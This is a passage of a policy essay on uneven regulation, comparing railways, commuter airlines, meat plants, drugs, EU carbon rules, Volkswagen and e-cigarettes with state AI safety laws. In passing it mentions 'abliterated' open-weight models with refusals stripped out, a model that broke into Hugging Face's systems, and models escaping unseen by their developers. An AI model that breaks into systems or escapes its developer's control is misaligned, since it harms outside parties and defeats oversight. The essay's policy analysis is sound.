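A penalty can deter other firms only if they hear about it. In 2009 OSHA, the workplace safety agency, began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a certain amount. Economist Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compared employers just above that amount with employers just below it, who had committed similar violations but were not publicised. After a press release, other workplaces nearby in the same sector committed fewer violations and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release.

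Managers don't necessarily remember the case that officials want them to. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), surveyed 233 American firms about severe penalties for pollution in their industries. Only 42 per cent could identify the leading case the researchers had in mind, but 89 per cent could name some enforcement action against another firm, and 63 per cent said they had acted in response to such a case.

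Most of the firms were already complying for other reasons. News of a penalty mainly reminded them to check their procedures and reassured them that competitors who cheated might not get away with it. That reassurance bears on fairness because a firm that has paid to follow a rule can take enforcement against a rival as a sign that its money was not wasted. If regulators wait, the firm has reason to conclude that it was.

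### Carrying a finding over to other firms

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use a case against one company to formally warn others. Under section 5(m)(1)(B) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, it can send them a notice of penalty offences, which describes conduct it found unfair or deceptive in the earlier case. The FTC normally cannot obtain a civil penalty for a company's first unfair or deceptive act. But if a company knows of the earlier finding and engages in the same conduct, the FTC can ask a federal court for penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

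Suppose the FTC rules that firm A deceived customers by advertising "independently tested" safeguards that no outsider had tested. The FTC could send the ruling to every other developer the next day. Firm B's low revenue would not protect it, because the ban on deception, unlike SB 53, has no revenue threshold. Firm A would still be the first company to face a case, but its rivals would then risk a penalty for making the same false claim.

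In October 2021, the FTC sent one of these notices, about fake reviews and misleading endorsements, to more than 700 companies. It said that receiving the notice did not mean a company had done anything wrong.

Even with the earlier finding, the FTC must prove the next company's conduct and show that the company actually knew it was unlawful. The company can also ask the court to review the FTC's legal reasoning. The earlier case must have ended in a contested order, so a settlement would not count. The notice covers only unfair or deceptive conduct, so it would help little against a developer that is honest about a dangerous model. A state legislature could write a similar provision into a safety law, so that a ruling against one developer's safeguards put every other covered developer on notice.

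### Which effect is likelier in AI

When a duty costs little, deterrence probably outweighs displacement among developers that the law already covers. Writing and publishing a safety plan adds almost nothing to the price of a model, so few customers would leave because of it. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and their lawyers would hear about the first SB 53 penalty within hours. A fine of $1 million is small for them, but the median fine in the factory study was small too. Deterrence depends on how the penalty compares with the gain from breaking the rule, and a company gains very little by not publishing a plan.

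The same fine would hardly deter a company from skipping a step that delayed a leading model by six weeks. When a duty slows development, a rival has more to gain from A's delay, and current state penalties give the rival less reason to slow down. Both effects could favour the less careful company.

There is little direct evidence about AI so far. OpenAI agreed to a staged release of GPT-5.6 Sol two weeks after the export order against Anthropic. That is consistent with deterrence, but officials had asked OpenAI to stage the release. Customer numbers from Anthropic's competitors for the weeks when Fable 5 was offline could be a good test of displacement if the companies published them.

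The Pentagon replaced most of its use of Claude within five months of blacklisting Anthropic, which shows that a large customer can switch quickly. It left for its own reasons, though, so the case doesn't show how many customers would switch over a safety rule. Max von Thun, of the Open Markets Institute, told Tom's Hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic lack large "moats" despite their many users. He also favours rules that would stop AI companies locking customers in as AI agents become part of everyday work. Such rules would be good for competition, but while safety duties remained uneven, they would also make it easier for unregulated rivals to take customers from a regulated firm.

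The effect on risk also depends on which customers leave. If a rule makes firm A contain its models more securely during testing, users will notice at most a higher price or a later release, and those who leave will mostly be ordinary customers. If the rule makes A's models refuse to help with hacking, the people most likely to leave include those the rule was meant to stop, along with security researchers with legitimate reasons to ask. A small number of departures could then shift a large share of the risk to unregulated rivals. The two-firm model leaves this out because it assumes every sale is equally dangerous.

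Those users can turn to open-weight models. Some people remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests and distribute the "abliterated" version. Catherine Flick, an ethicist at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that this makes a model answer questions it would previously have declined, but doesn't make it more capable. No regulator can recall the copies people have already downloaded. For deliberate misuse, such a model could easily exceed the limits of 2.8 or even 6 in the earlier table.

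The main protection is that open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If Mozilla's estimate of just over four months is right, and dangerous abilities follow the general trend, safeguards on the leading closed models can keep a new ability from most criminals for about that long. This works only if every closed developer at the frontier has adequate safeguards. Four months would be enough to fix many of the software flaws that a new model can find, but not to prepare for every kind of attack. The average lag may also be misleading, because open-weight models could catch up faster in hacking than in other fields.

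A four-month lag also limits what honest customers gain by switching to an open model. A business that left a closed model because a rule had delayed its successor by six weeks would be moving to a less capable one. It might still do so to save money, but then the rule would be only part of the reason. It would more likely switch to a competing closed developer with an equally good model, and American law can reach that company.

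State enforcement does much less to deter Chinese developers that do little business in the United States. Even so, ByteDance, TikTok's parent, has set up an alignment and preparedness team to study risks from more capable systems, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. Whether displacement to such a company raises total risk depends on how its safeguards compare with firm A's, which outsiders can seldom measure. A company that wants relief on these grounds should have to name the rival and provide test results, much as the Supreme Court expected of Universal-Rundle.

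The small number of developers also makes the regulator's task easier. The regulators Shimshack and Ward studied relied on reputation because they could not fine every mill that broke a limit. An agency that supervises five or six frontier developers could investigate all of them, so it would not have to rely on one company's penalty to deter the others.

A very small office might have the opposite problem. Evans and colleagues point out that enforcement against one firm can encourage others to break the rules if it uses up the staff who would have investigated them. If California's attorney general put all his new AI specialists on a long case against firm A, a rival that the Act also covers might neglect safety that year because it expected no investigation. He could reduce that risk by asking every covered developer for the same safety records on the day he sues A, and by announcing when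 his office will start to review them.

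## Industries whose rules reached some firms before others

American lawmakers regulated railways decades before lorries, and held large airlines to stricter standards than small ones. The European Union charged its own factories for carbon emissions long before it charged importers. Some of these differences ended on a date set in the rule, while others ended only after people died or the firms already covered lobbied for a change.

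### Railways and lorries

Many farmers and merchants in nineteenth-century America could ship their goods on only one railway, and they complained that it overcharged them. Several Midwestern states set maximum rates. In October 1886 the Supreme Court held in the *Wabash* case that states could not regulate rates for journeys that crossed state lines, and no federal law limited those rates. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act less than four months later, after nearly twenty years and more than 150 bills, according to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. The Act required "reasonable and just" charges and created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC).

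The new law did little to restrain the railways at first. The ICC lost 15 of its first 16 lawsuits against them, according to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Commission*, and it needed a court order to make its rulings binding until Congress changed the law in 1906.

Lorries came under federal economic regulation in 1935, 48 years after the railways, though they had become serious competitors only after the First World War. Railways had to publish their rates, so lorry owners could look them up and quote lower ones. *Sunsetting the ICC* explains that Congress could have restored equality by deregulating the railways but chose to regulate lorries instead. In *Trucking Deregulation*, the economist Thomas Gale Moore attributes the 1935 law to persistent lobbying by state regulators, the ICC and especially the railways, which had been losing business.

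The railways' campaign supports the earlier argument that a regulated firm has a commercial reason to get its rivals regulated too. But the 1935 law also protected existing truckers. They could get a certificate automatically if they documented their past service, while a newcomer had to show that the public needed another carrier. A law that licensed today's AI developers automatically but made new ones prove they were needed would have the same fault.

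It is hard to say how much business the railways lost because of the uneven rules, since trucks could also collect goods from a factory door and the Depression reduced all traffic. Most economists came to believe that the 1935 trucking law kept freight prices high, and Congress began removing the controls on both industries in earnest in 1980. By the end of 1995, truckers no longer had to file their rates with the government, according to Econlib's *History of Regulation*.

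The comparison with AI fails because the harm falls on different people. The Interstate Commerce Act protected customers from high prices, so a merchant who switched to a cheap lorry had escaped the problem the Act was meant to solve. But a customer who leaves a careful AI developer for a careless one may increase the danger to other people.

### Commuter airlines

In 1953 American regulators divided aircraft at a take-off weight of 12,500 pounds. Most heavier aircraft carried 20 or more passengers on scheduled flights, under rules later called Part 121. Lighter ones were mainly air taxis carrying fewer than ten passengers, under looser rules later called Part 135. The division was reasonable, since a six-seat aircraft has no room for all the safety equipment of a large jet.

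The Federal Aviation Administration's final rule *Commuter Operations and General Certification and Operations Requirements* (December 1995) describes how manufacturers began building light aircraft with nearly 20 seats in the late 1960s, and how some air-taxi companies used them to run scheduled services under the looser rules of Part 135. When Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, large airlines dropped many small towns and commuter airlines replaced them. By 1993, commuter airlines under Part 135 carried about 25 million passengers a year. Some manufacturers kept their designs at 19 seats to avoid the stricter design standards for larger aircraft.

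Large airlines had less reason to object than the railways did. In its March 1995 proposal, which had the same title as the final rule, the FAA noted that many large airlines sold seats on commuter flights under their own names and some owned the commuter airline. The pressure came mostly from others, including the pilots' union and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes.

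Three fatal crashes then brought the issue to public attention. A commuter aircraft crashed at Hibbing, Minnesota, in December 1993, killing 18 people, and another crashed at Columbus, Ohio, a month later, killing five. In December 1994 a third crashed at Raleigh-Durham, North Carolina, killing most of those on board. A year later, the FAA's final rule moved scheduled flights in aircraft with 10 to 30 seats into Part 121, ending a gap that had lasted more than 25 years.

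The aviation journalist Ramon Lopez reported that the regional airlines tried to weaken the proposal. Some argued that pilot error had caused the crashes and that the new rules would not have prevented it. Others warned that operators would switch to aircraft with nine seats or fewer, which would stay under Part 135, or that passengers would drive rather than pay higher fares. Samoa Air, whose longest flight took 35 minutes, saw no use for a licensed dispatcher, who plans each flight with the pilot and follows its progress from the ground.

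The FAA thought pilot error was a reason for the rule, because better training and a dispatcher who checks the pilot's work can prevent mistakes. But it took the warning about smaller aircraft seriously, because these aircraft had even higher accident rates. It therefore applied the rules on training and dispatchers quickly and allowed more time for expensive changes to aircraft. The agency also compromised on several items of equipment, according to FlightGlobal. An AI regulator worried about displacement could similarly require incident reports and staff training at once and phase in duties that take a lot of computing power.

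The accident rate for commuter airlines had already fallen by three-quarters between 1980 and 1993, as the FAA gradually tightened Part 135. It was still higher than the rate for large airlines, and the FAA predicted that the gap would result in 67 extra accidents over the next 15 years. That prediction helped to justify the rule, but it isn't evidence that the rule worked. Later statistics are hard to compare with earlier ones because aircraft with 10 to 30 seats moved into the large airlines' category in 1997, leaving only the smallest aircraft in the commuter category.

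The 19-seat aircraft closely parallels an AI model trained with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations, because a company can design either one to stay below a threshold without making it safer. The FAA conceded that, with hindsight, it would have tried to keep a single set of requirements from the start. Its new rule still set another threshold at ten seats, and a passengers' association objected that the rule left out the least safe aircraft.

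Passengers can also put pressure on an airline by not buying tickets, but most victims of an AI accident have no such leverage over the developer. One commenter told the FAA that the crashes had cut the number of commuter passengers by 12 per cent. Hugging Face, for example, was not a customer for the model that broke into its systems, so it had no purchases to withhold. An airline also can't hide a crash, whereas a developer may be the only one to know that its model has escaped.

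### Meat and poultry plants

In 1993 hamburgers contaminated with *E. coli* bacteria killed four American children. Government inspectors had relied mainly on looking at, smelling and touching the meat, which does not reveal bacteria. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, responded in July 1996 with a rule requiring each plant to identify the steps at which contamination could occur, set limits such as a maximum chilling temperature, and keep records showing that it stayed within them. The industry calls this system HACCP, short for hazard analysis and critical control points.

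The rule set different start dates according to the size of the plant, as FSIS announced:

| Plant | HACCP starts |
|---|---|
| 500 or more employees | 26 January 1998 |
| 10 to 499 employees | 25 January 1999 |
| Fewer than 10 employees, or annual sales below $2.5 million | 25 January 2000 |

Limits on *Salmonella* followed the same timetable. But every plant had to adopt written sanitation procedures on 27 January 1997, and slaughter plants of all sizes had to start testing for *E. coli* that day.

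The timetable was partly a response to complaints from small plants, which said they lacked the time and training to prepare. FSIS set the dates by plant size instead of product type, according to its summary. The first stage covered only a little over 300 plants but brought 75 per cent of slaughter production under the new system, FSIS reported. That share was a reason to start with large plants, even though they could have complained that contaminated beef from a small competitor is no safer. The whole rule applied to about 6,500 federally inspected plants and 2,550 state-inspected ones, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *FSIS completes review of PR HACCP systems final rule*.

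Phasing also helped FSIS. The agency trained about 2,400 of its staff for the first stage, and it described how hard it was to do this while officials were still writing the policies. If every plant had started on the same day, many would have had inspectors who did not understand the system. California's attorney general, who was still planning to hire AI specialists weeks before SB 53 took effect, might also have benefited from phasing.

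The gap closed after two years, on the date set in the rule. *Salmonella* contamination on broiler chicken carcasses fell by 56 per cent between 1995 and 2000, and there were 190,000 fewer cases of illness from that source in 2000 than in 1995, according to a 2012 study by Williams and Ebel cited in Food Safety News' *25 years later FSIS final rule on pathogen reduction*. The fall is encouraging, but comparing two years can't separate the rule's effect from other changes in the industry, or show how many people became ill because small plants had extra time.

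This is the most orderly of these rollouts, and it resembles the staged duties in Illinois and the EU AI Act. Like this rollout, the proposed FRONTIER Act combines basic duties for everyone with heavier ones for large firms.

Size predicted danger much better among meat plants than it does among AI developers. A plant that processes a thousandth of the country's chicken can contaminate only about a thousandth of it, while a small laboratory can release a model that millions of people copy. A two-year delay also matters more in AI. A small meat plant did much the same work in 2000 as in 1998, but OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in less than eleven months.

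### Medicines sold without approval

American law generally requires a company to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The FDA acknowledges that some drugs, mostly older ones, nevertheless stayed on sale without approval. The law covered all the companies that sold them, so the inequality came from enforcement. A company that paid for the studies needed for approval had to compete with others that had not.

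The FDA said it could not act against every unapproved drug at once. In June 2006 it published an order of priority, which it revised in 2011. Drugs with serious safety risks, no good evidence that they worked or fraudulent advertising came near the top, according to RAPS's *FDA targets unapproved drugs for enforcement action* (2011). The agency also addressed the complaint of a company that had obtained approval. Once the FDA approved one version of a drug, it would normally give the makers of unapproved versions about a year before acting against them.

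In February 2008, after reports of 23 deaths, the FDA acted against the injectable form of colchicine, an old treatment for gout. It gave companies 30 days to stop making the injections and 180 days to stop shipping them, according to Pink Sheet's *Unapproved colchicine drugs face FDA enforcement*. In July 2009 the agency approved Colcrys, a colchicine tablet made by Mutual Pharmaceutical. Other companies kept selling unapproved tablets until the FDA ordered them off the market about fourteen months later, leaving Colcrys as the only approved product, Managed Healthcare Executive (2010) reported.

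Without waiting for the FDA to act, Mutual's parent company sued to remove rival versions of colchicine from the market and raised the drug's price from 9 cents to $4.85 a tablet, as the physicians Aaron Kesselheim and Daniel Solomon wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2010. The pricing drew political criticism, according to Citeline's *Colcrys Promo Eats Pavement As FDA Objects To Ad*.

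Patients did get some benefit for the money, because a trial conducted for the approval found that a low dose relieved gout attacks about as well as the traditional high dose, with fewer side effects. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said the old treatment would probably have continued without the agency's review. But a much smaller reward might have paid for the same trial.

The prices of other drugs rose less. According to The Rheumatologist, a 2017 analysis of 34 previously unapproved drugs found that prices rose by a median of 37 per cent within two years of approval, with the middle half of increases between 23 and 204 per cent, and that shortages became more common and lasted longer. About 90 per cent of the drugs were approved through a route that does not require new clinical trials, so some of these increases probably paid for little new evidence. The government ended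 the programme in November 2020, citing prices and shortages, but a new administration reversed that decision in 2021.

The FDA's transition used a cut-off date, a feature worth copying. Its 2011 guide limited leniency to unapproved drugs already on sale by that date in September 2011 (FDA, 2011). A company that introduced a new unapproved drug later could not expect leniency, so the number of firms with an advantage could only shrink. The EU AI Act treats older models similarly.

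An AI developer that pays for independent tests is in much the same position as Mutual was before October 2010. If a regulator removes untested competitors, it rewards the developer for being careful but may also give it a temporary monopoly. A monopoly is less likely when five or six developers sell comparable models, if more than one can pass the tests. The regulator could also deny the first developer any exclusive right and let the others qualify in the same way.

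Colchicine is a poor guide to how long a transition should last for AI developers. Every manufacturer's tablets contained the same substance, which patients had taken for decades, so another year added little uncertainty. Test results from one developer's AI model are much weaker evidence about another developer's model, which may also be replaced before the year is over.

### The European carbon market

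The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, requires power stations and large factories to hand over one tradable permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Manufacturers of steel, cement and aluminium argued that this would raise their costs and help foreign competitors, who usually paid nothing for their emissions. The EU kept the requirement but compensated these industries by giving them most of their permits free.

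The number of free permits a plant receives depends on a benchmark, which is the average emissions of the cleanest 10 per cent of plants that make the same product, according to SteelOrbis' *European Commission*. Suppose the benchmark is 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per tonne of product and a permit costs €80. A plant that makes 100,000 tonnes of product and emits 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide receives 100,000 free permits and buys the other 50,000. It pays €4 million instead of the €12 million it would pay without free permits.

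If the plant cuts its emissions by 10,000 tonnes, it saves €800,000, the same amount it would save if it had to buy every permit. A plant exempt from the system would save nothing by making the same cut. Compensation can offset most of the cost to the plant without removing its incentive to pollute less. But it is less effective at encouraging customers to use less steel, because the price of steel does not rise as much.

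In a 2023 study, the economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Daniel Nachtigall and Frank Venmans compared plants covered by the EU's emissions trading system with similar plants outside it. They estimated that the system had cut emissions by about 10 per cent between 2005 and 2012, and found no harm to the covered companies' profits or employment. Permits were mostly free and often cheap during that period, so a stricter system might have cost companies more.

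Free permits are expensive for the public because governments could have sold them. SteelOrbis reports that 15 member states also paid industries €6.9 billion in 2025 to compensate for higher electricity costs. Companies that receive such help have a reason to defend it long after they stop needing it.

### The border levy

The EU's longer-term answer is a levy on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). Importers of iron, steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity must pay for the emissions released in making them. After a transitional phase from 2023 to 2025, the definitive regime began on 1 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*.

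As the levy rises, free permits for European producers of the same goods will fall by 2.5 per cent in 2026, 5 per cent in 2027 and nearly 50 per cent by 2030, and will end in 2034, according to S&P Global's *Europe's steel industry faces its 2026 reckoning with CBAM* (2026). On that schedule, European and foreign producers will first face the same charge on goods sold in Europe 29 years after the carbon market started.

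The EU's carbon border levy exempts companies that import less than 50 tonnes of most covered goods a year. This should spare about 90 per cent of importers while covering at least 99 per cent of emissions, according to Mondaq's *Operationalisation And Simplification Of The EU CBAM*. Unlike California's revenue threshold, this one tracks harm fairly closely, and officials can adjust it if it starts to exempt too large a share of emissions.

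Announcing a start date years ahead is of limited use if the regulator doesn't finish the details until the last month. Importers complained that the EU had not given them time to prepare for its carbon border tax. The Commission published more than 1,600 pages of calculation factors in December 2025, when many companies had already signed their contracts for 2026, according to S&P Global's *European steel sector reels from carbon border tax hit* (2026).

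The levy also leaves gaps. A manufacturer could avoid it by making a washing machine abroad from untaxed steel and shipping the finished product to Europe, so the Commission has proposed extending it to 180 such products from 2028. The levy does not raise costs for foreign companies that compete with European steelmakers in other markets. In 2027, British steel exporters will still face the EU levy, while EU steel will be exempt from Britain's version. The trade association UK Steel wants the two exemptions to start at the same time, according to SteelOrbis' *UK Steel urges government to reverse early CBAM exemption*.

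The dates may still change. In July 2026 the Commission proposed that from 2031 a company should receive free permits only if it invests in cleaner production. It would get 80 per cent of them once its plan was approved and the rest after showing results. Jüri Ratas, an Estonian member of the European Parliament, wanted to drop that condition and slow the loss of free permits in industries the levy protects. The Parliament's industry committee could not agree on a position in November, according to Dekarbo update's *Reforma emisních povolenek se komplikuje*.

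### The suspended charge on long-haul flights

The EU was much more lenient with airlines. Under a 2008 law, its carbon market was to cover every flight to or from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The original annual cap was 221.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to EASA's *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*.

Foreign governments objected. The US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines to take part, and European manufacturers feared losing aircraft orders worth billions of euros. In November 2012 the European Commission proposed pausing the rules for one year for flights to and from other countries, to give the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, time to negotiate a global scheme. T&E, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, blamed the pause on international pressure, particularly from the United States.

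The EU has extended the pause several times, and it now runs until 31 December 2026, according to GreenAir News. Flights within the area have remained in the carbon market. An airline therefore needs permits to fly from Stockholm to Paris, but not from Paris to New York.

ICAO agreed a global scheme called CORSIA in 2016, but it is much weaker than the carbon market. Airlines buy credits from climate projects elsewhere, and only for emissions above 85 per cent of the 2019 level (SWP 2026). If emissions on the covered routes matched those of 2019, airlines would have to offset only about 15 per cent of them. In July 2026 the Commission concluded that governments had not strengthened the scheme.

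Marie Owens Thomsen, chief economist of the airlines' trade association IATA, argues in *Europe and the ETS* (2026) that Europe's retreat made the global agreement possible. She may be right that governments would not have negotiated under a charge they considered illegitimate. But the threat of its return probably also encouraged them to agree on something, and they have had less reason to improve the agreement while the EU keeps extending the pause.

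The Commission now proposes to restore part of the charge from 2029, covering most departing flights to destinations within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt. Dubai is about 4,850 kilometres away and New York is well outside the limit, according to Realtid's *Nytt klimatbråk kan göra flygresan till Dubai dyrare*. Routes with low emissions and those to many of the poorest countries would stay exempt, according to Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026). The longest flights would stay exempt until at least 2032, according to T&E's *EU takes half-hearted step towards taxing international flights*. The group estimates that 47 per cent of European aviation emissions would still carry no carbon price.

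This compromise creates a new complaint about fairness. On a trip from Paris to Bangkok through Dubai, the first flight would need permits, while a direct flight would need none. *Middle Eastern states oppose EU aviation emissions plan* (Corry, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia opposed the plan at an ICAO conference in November, with support from Kuwait, Qatar and Egypt. The four states want CORSIA to be the only scheme for international flights. But campaigners and some companies had asked the Commission in April to cover all departing flights (*Joint letter aviation ETS scope extension*, 2026), which would at least treat direct and connecting flights alike.

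Carbon emissions resemble AI in that much of the harm falls on people who bought nothing from the company, and foreign competition is central to both. But each tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a company emits it, and officials can measure emissions far more easily than the danger of a model. The EU also had time for a slow transition because climate damage builds up over decades, while a single AI accident could do its harm in days.

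### Compensating a developer instead of exempting it

Free permits suggest an answer to firm A that is missing from the earlier arguments. The government could enforce the rule against A in full and pay part of A's compliance costs until B has to comply too.

Suppose closer monitoring costs developer A $100 million a year, and the most efficient developer could do it for $70 million. The government might pay A a fixed $60 million if its monitoring meets the standard. A would still have a reason to look for cheaper methods, because it would keep the savings. The payments would end when the rule reached developer B. The rule would protect the public from the first day, which it would not do if the government waited.

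The amount of any subsidy would be hard to set. The EU can base its benchmarks on many plants that make similar products, but only a few developers train frontier models, and each could exaggerate its costs. Voters may also object to subsidising a company with billions in revenue. That objection is fair if the subsidy pays for a published safety plan, which costs A very little, but weaker if it pays for an expensive measure that mainly protects outsiders.

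If an order delays A's next model by six weeks, money can't restore that time, and nobody can say in advance what the lost lead would be worth. Keeping the order short would probably help A more than a payment would.

A government can do something similar to the border levy by requiring every model sold in its territory to pass the same tests, whoever made it. This would be simpler than CBAM in one respect, because officials can test a foreign model directly, while they have to estimate the emissions of many foreign steelworks. But it would be harder to enforce for open-weight models, because anyone can download them, while steel has to pass through customs with a named importer.

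### Why some gaps closed sooner

The meat rule reached the remaining firms fastest because the original rule set the later dates, so bringing in the small plants took no further vote. The pause in the charge for flights was also set to end automatically, but the EU kept passing laws to extend it. Small meat plants had no foreign government to threaten retaliation on their behalf. A date for bringing a small American developer under a safety law is therefore more likely to hold than a date for a Chinese developer or one with powerful allies in Washington.

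Accidents can overcome that kind of resistance, but they are a bad way to decide when to extend a rule. Commuter airlines were known to have a higher accident rate before the Hibbing crash. By the time crashes drew attention to the problem, the NTSB had been studying the industry for years. It soon had specific recommendations ready, so the FAA could propose a rule within months. After the Hugging Face intrusion, by contrast, OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53 in the last days of the legislative session. Lawmakers could prepare by drafting the next extension of a safety law before they need it.

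Unregulated competitors were costing the railways and Mutual's parent company money, so both had reason to seek regulation without waiting for an accident. Both helped to close a gap in the rules in ways that also reduced competition. An AI developer's lobbying could likewise help bring its rivals under a safety law, but lawmakers would need to check that the terms did not also keep out newcomers who could meet the same standard.

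The EU did roughly what firm A asks for when it suspended its permit rule for long-haul flights until other governments had agreed to a common rule. Fourteen years later, most of those flights still need no EU permits, and the common rule is far weaker than the one the EU suspended.

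## Industries in which one firm was pursued while others did the same

American officials acted against the carmaker Volkswagen, the e-cigarette company Juul and the insurer MetLife while other companies went on selling similar products or running similar risks. A large American meat plant could look up when the rules that bound it would apply to its smallest competitor, but these three companies had no such date.

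### Volkswagen

In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured the emissions of three diesel cars on real roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW X5, mostly stayed within it. These results led regulators to Volkswagen, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

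On 18 September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of breaking the Clean Air Act. Software in the cars detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving some cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The case grew to cover about 590,000 cars, including Audis and Porsches.

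Other carmakers' diesels also polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Britain's Department for Transport tested nearly 40 popular models and published the results in April 2016. None met the laboratory limit on the road, and the newest group averaged about six times that limit. But the department found no test-cheating software outside the Volkswagen group. European law at the time applied the limits only in the laboratory and let makers weaken emissions controls where this protected the engine. A rival whose cars polluted as much as Volkswagen's had therefore not necessarily broken the law as Volkswagen had.

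The US authorities did go on to pursue other companies, including Cummins, which makes the diesel engines in many Ram pickup trucks.

| Company | Case became public | Vehicles or engines | Civil penalty | Penalty per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | September 2015 | 590,000 | $1.5 billion | about $2,500 |
| Fiat Chrysler | January 2017 | 104,000 | $305 million | about $2,900 |
| Daimler | September 2020 | 250,000 | $875 million | $3,500 |
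| Cummins | December 2023 | 960,000 | $1.675 billion | about $1,700 |

The comparison is rough because Volkswagen's $1.5 billion also settled customs and financial claims, and about a third of the Cummins engines had allegedly undisclosed software that the government did not call a cheating device. Still, Volkswagen's civil penalty per vehicle was within the range that the later companies paid, so being first doesn't seem to have increased it.

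Volkswagen's criminal penalty was much larger than any other company's. It paid $2.8 billion, or roughly $4,700 per car, and pleaded guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice. The company admitted that employees had misled regulators who asked about the road tests and had destroyed documents. Fiat Chrysler's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2022 and paid about $300 million, or roughly $2,900 per vehicle. Daimler and Cummins settled their civil cases without admitting wrongdoing. The companies that received the extra punishment had admitted deceiving the government, which is a good reason to punish them more.

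Volkswagen also had to offer to buy back most of its cars, in a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion. The cost was partly due to how hard the cars were to fix. EPA approved the first repair in January 2017, sixteen months after the accusation, and rejected another that September.

Volkswagen could reasonably complain that its rivals faced enforcement much later, Fiat Chrysler after sixteen months and Cummins after more than eight years, but the EPA had not been indifferent to them. One week after accusing Volkswagen, the agency wrote to all vehicle makers that it would add tests designed to find cheating software, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported. It later said that these tests had exposed the Fiat Chrysler vehicles.

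Deterrence was less successful. The government alleged that Cummins put cheating software in pickup engines up to the 2019 model year, several years after the most publicised emissions case in history. If that is right, a huge penalty and a warning letter did not stop a company that had every reason to notice both. The studies of paper mills and factories suggested a stronger effect, but they covered pollution that plants had to report every month. Cheating software is harder to detect, and a company that doesn't expect to be caught has less to fear from another company's fine.

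Enforcement against Volkswagen probably still made the public safer. The company repaired hundreds of thousands of dirty cars or took them off the road, and regulators learned to test for something they had been missing. From September 2017, the EU also required on-road tests for new car models from every maker, a change it had been preparing before the scandal.

### E-cigarettes

In August 2016 the FDA gained authority over e-cigarettes. Makers then needed its permission to sell any product introduced since February 2007, which included nearly all e-cigarettes. The FDA delayed enforcement, and in August 2017 it adopted a policy giving companies until 2022 to apply for e-cigarettes that were already on sale in August 2016. A federal court struck down that policy in May 2019.

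The share of high-school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past month rose from 11.7 per cent in 2017 to 27.5 per cent in 2019, according to surveys cited in the FDA's *Enforcement Priorities for Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems (ENDS) and Other Deemed Products* (2020). In January 2020 the agency announced that from 6 February it would act first against flavoured products that used a cartridge, except those flavoured with tobacco or menthol. It would also prioritise action against any e-cigarette whose maker marketed it to minors or did too little to keep it from them.

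Every e-cigarette on sale at that point was illegal. The tobacco researcher Glantz (2020) pointed out in *FDA announces enforcement plan for some flavored e-cigs; local action remains key* that the FDA had not been enforcing the law against any of them and was only going to start enforcing it against some. This was selective enforcement, but the FDA published its criterion and its reasons, much as Davis had recommended.

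The FDA had good but incomplete reasons for targeting cartridge products. Most young users named a cartridge product as their usual brand, and the leading brand, Juul, had about 70 per cent of the market. Cartridge devices were small enough to hide in a hand and needed no settings or assembly. One commenter told the FDA that a single company's product had caused the rise and that the agency should target only that product. The FDA instead chose a category that included Juul's competitors. It also wanted to leave adult smokers some alternatives to cigarettes, and to spare small vape shops, which mostly sold other kinds of device.

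The FDA's policy on flavoured cartridges did not cover disposable e-cigarettes, because its definition of a cartridge product excluded any device sold as one sealed unit. Counter Tobacco's *FDA Issues Official Guidance on New Federal Flavor Ban* described the exemption as soon as the policy came out. Like cartridge products, flavoured disposables are small, easy to hide and ready to use. The agency could still act against a disposable if its maker targeted minors, but it would first have to show that the maker had done so, whereas it could identify a mango-flavoured cartridge from the packet.

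The next National Youth Tobacco Survey found that 26.5 per cent of high-school students who vaped used mainly disposables, up from 2.4 per cent a year earlier. The share of high-school students who vaped fell from 27.5 to 19.6 per cent. Together, these figures imply that the share of all students who mainly used disposables rose from about 0.7 to 5.2 per cent, while the share who mainly used anything else fell from about 26.8 to 14.4 per cent. As a rough measure of displacement, the growth in disposables offset a little over a third of that fall.

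The FDA's policy cannot explain all of this, because researchers carried out the survey between mid-January and mid-March 2020, and many students answered before enforcement began. Juul had withdrawn its fruit and mint flavours in the United States the previous autumn. Congress had raised the minimum age for buying tobacco products to 21 in December, and an outbreak of lung injuries, which officials linked mostly to cannabis products, had made many people afraid of vaping. But all the pressure on flavoured cartridges encouraged teenagers to switch products, and an official who knew that they wanted sweet flavours in a small device could have predicted what some of them would switch to.

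Commenters on a draft of the policy warned that if the FDA left mint and menthol alone, young people would switch to them from the flavours it restricted. The agency accepted the point about mint, which nearly half of 17- and 18-year-old Juul users preferred, and restricted it too. It left out menthol, which only 5.9 per cent of them preferred. But that figure reflected teenagers' choices while mint was still available, so it was weak evidence of what they would choose without mint.

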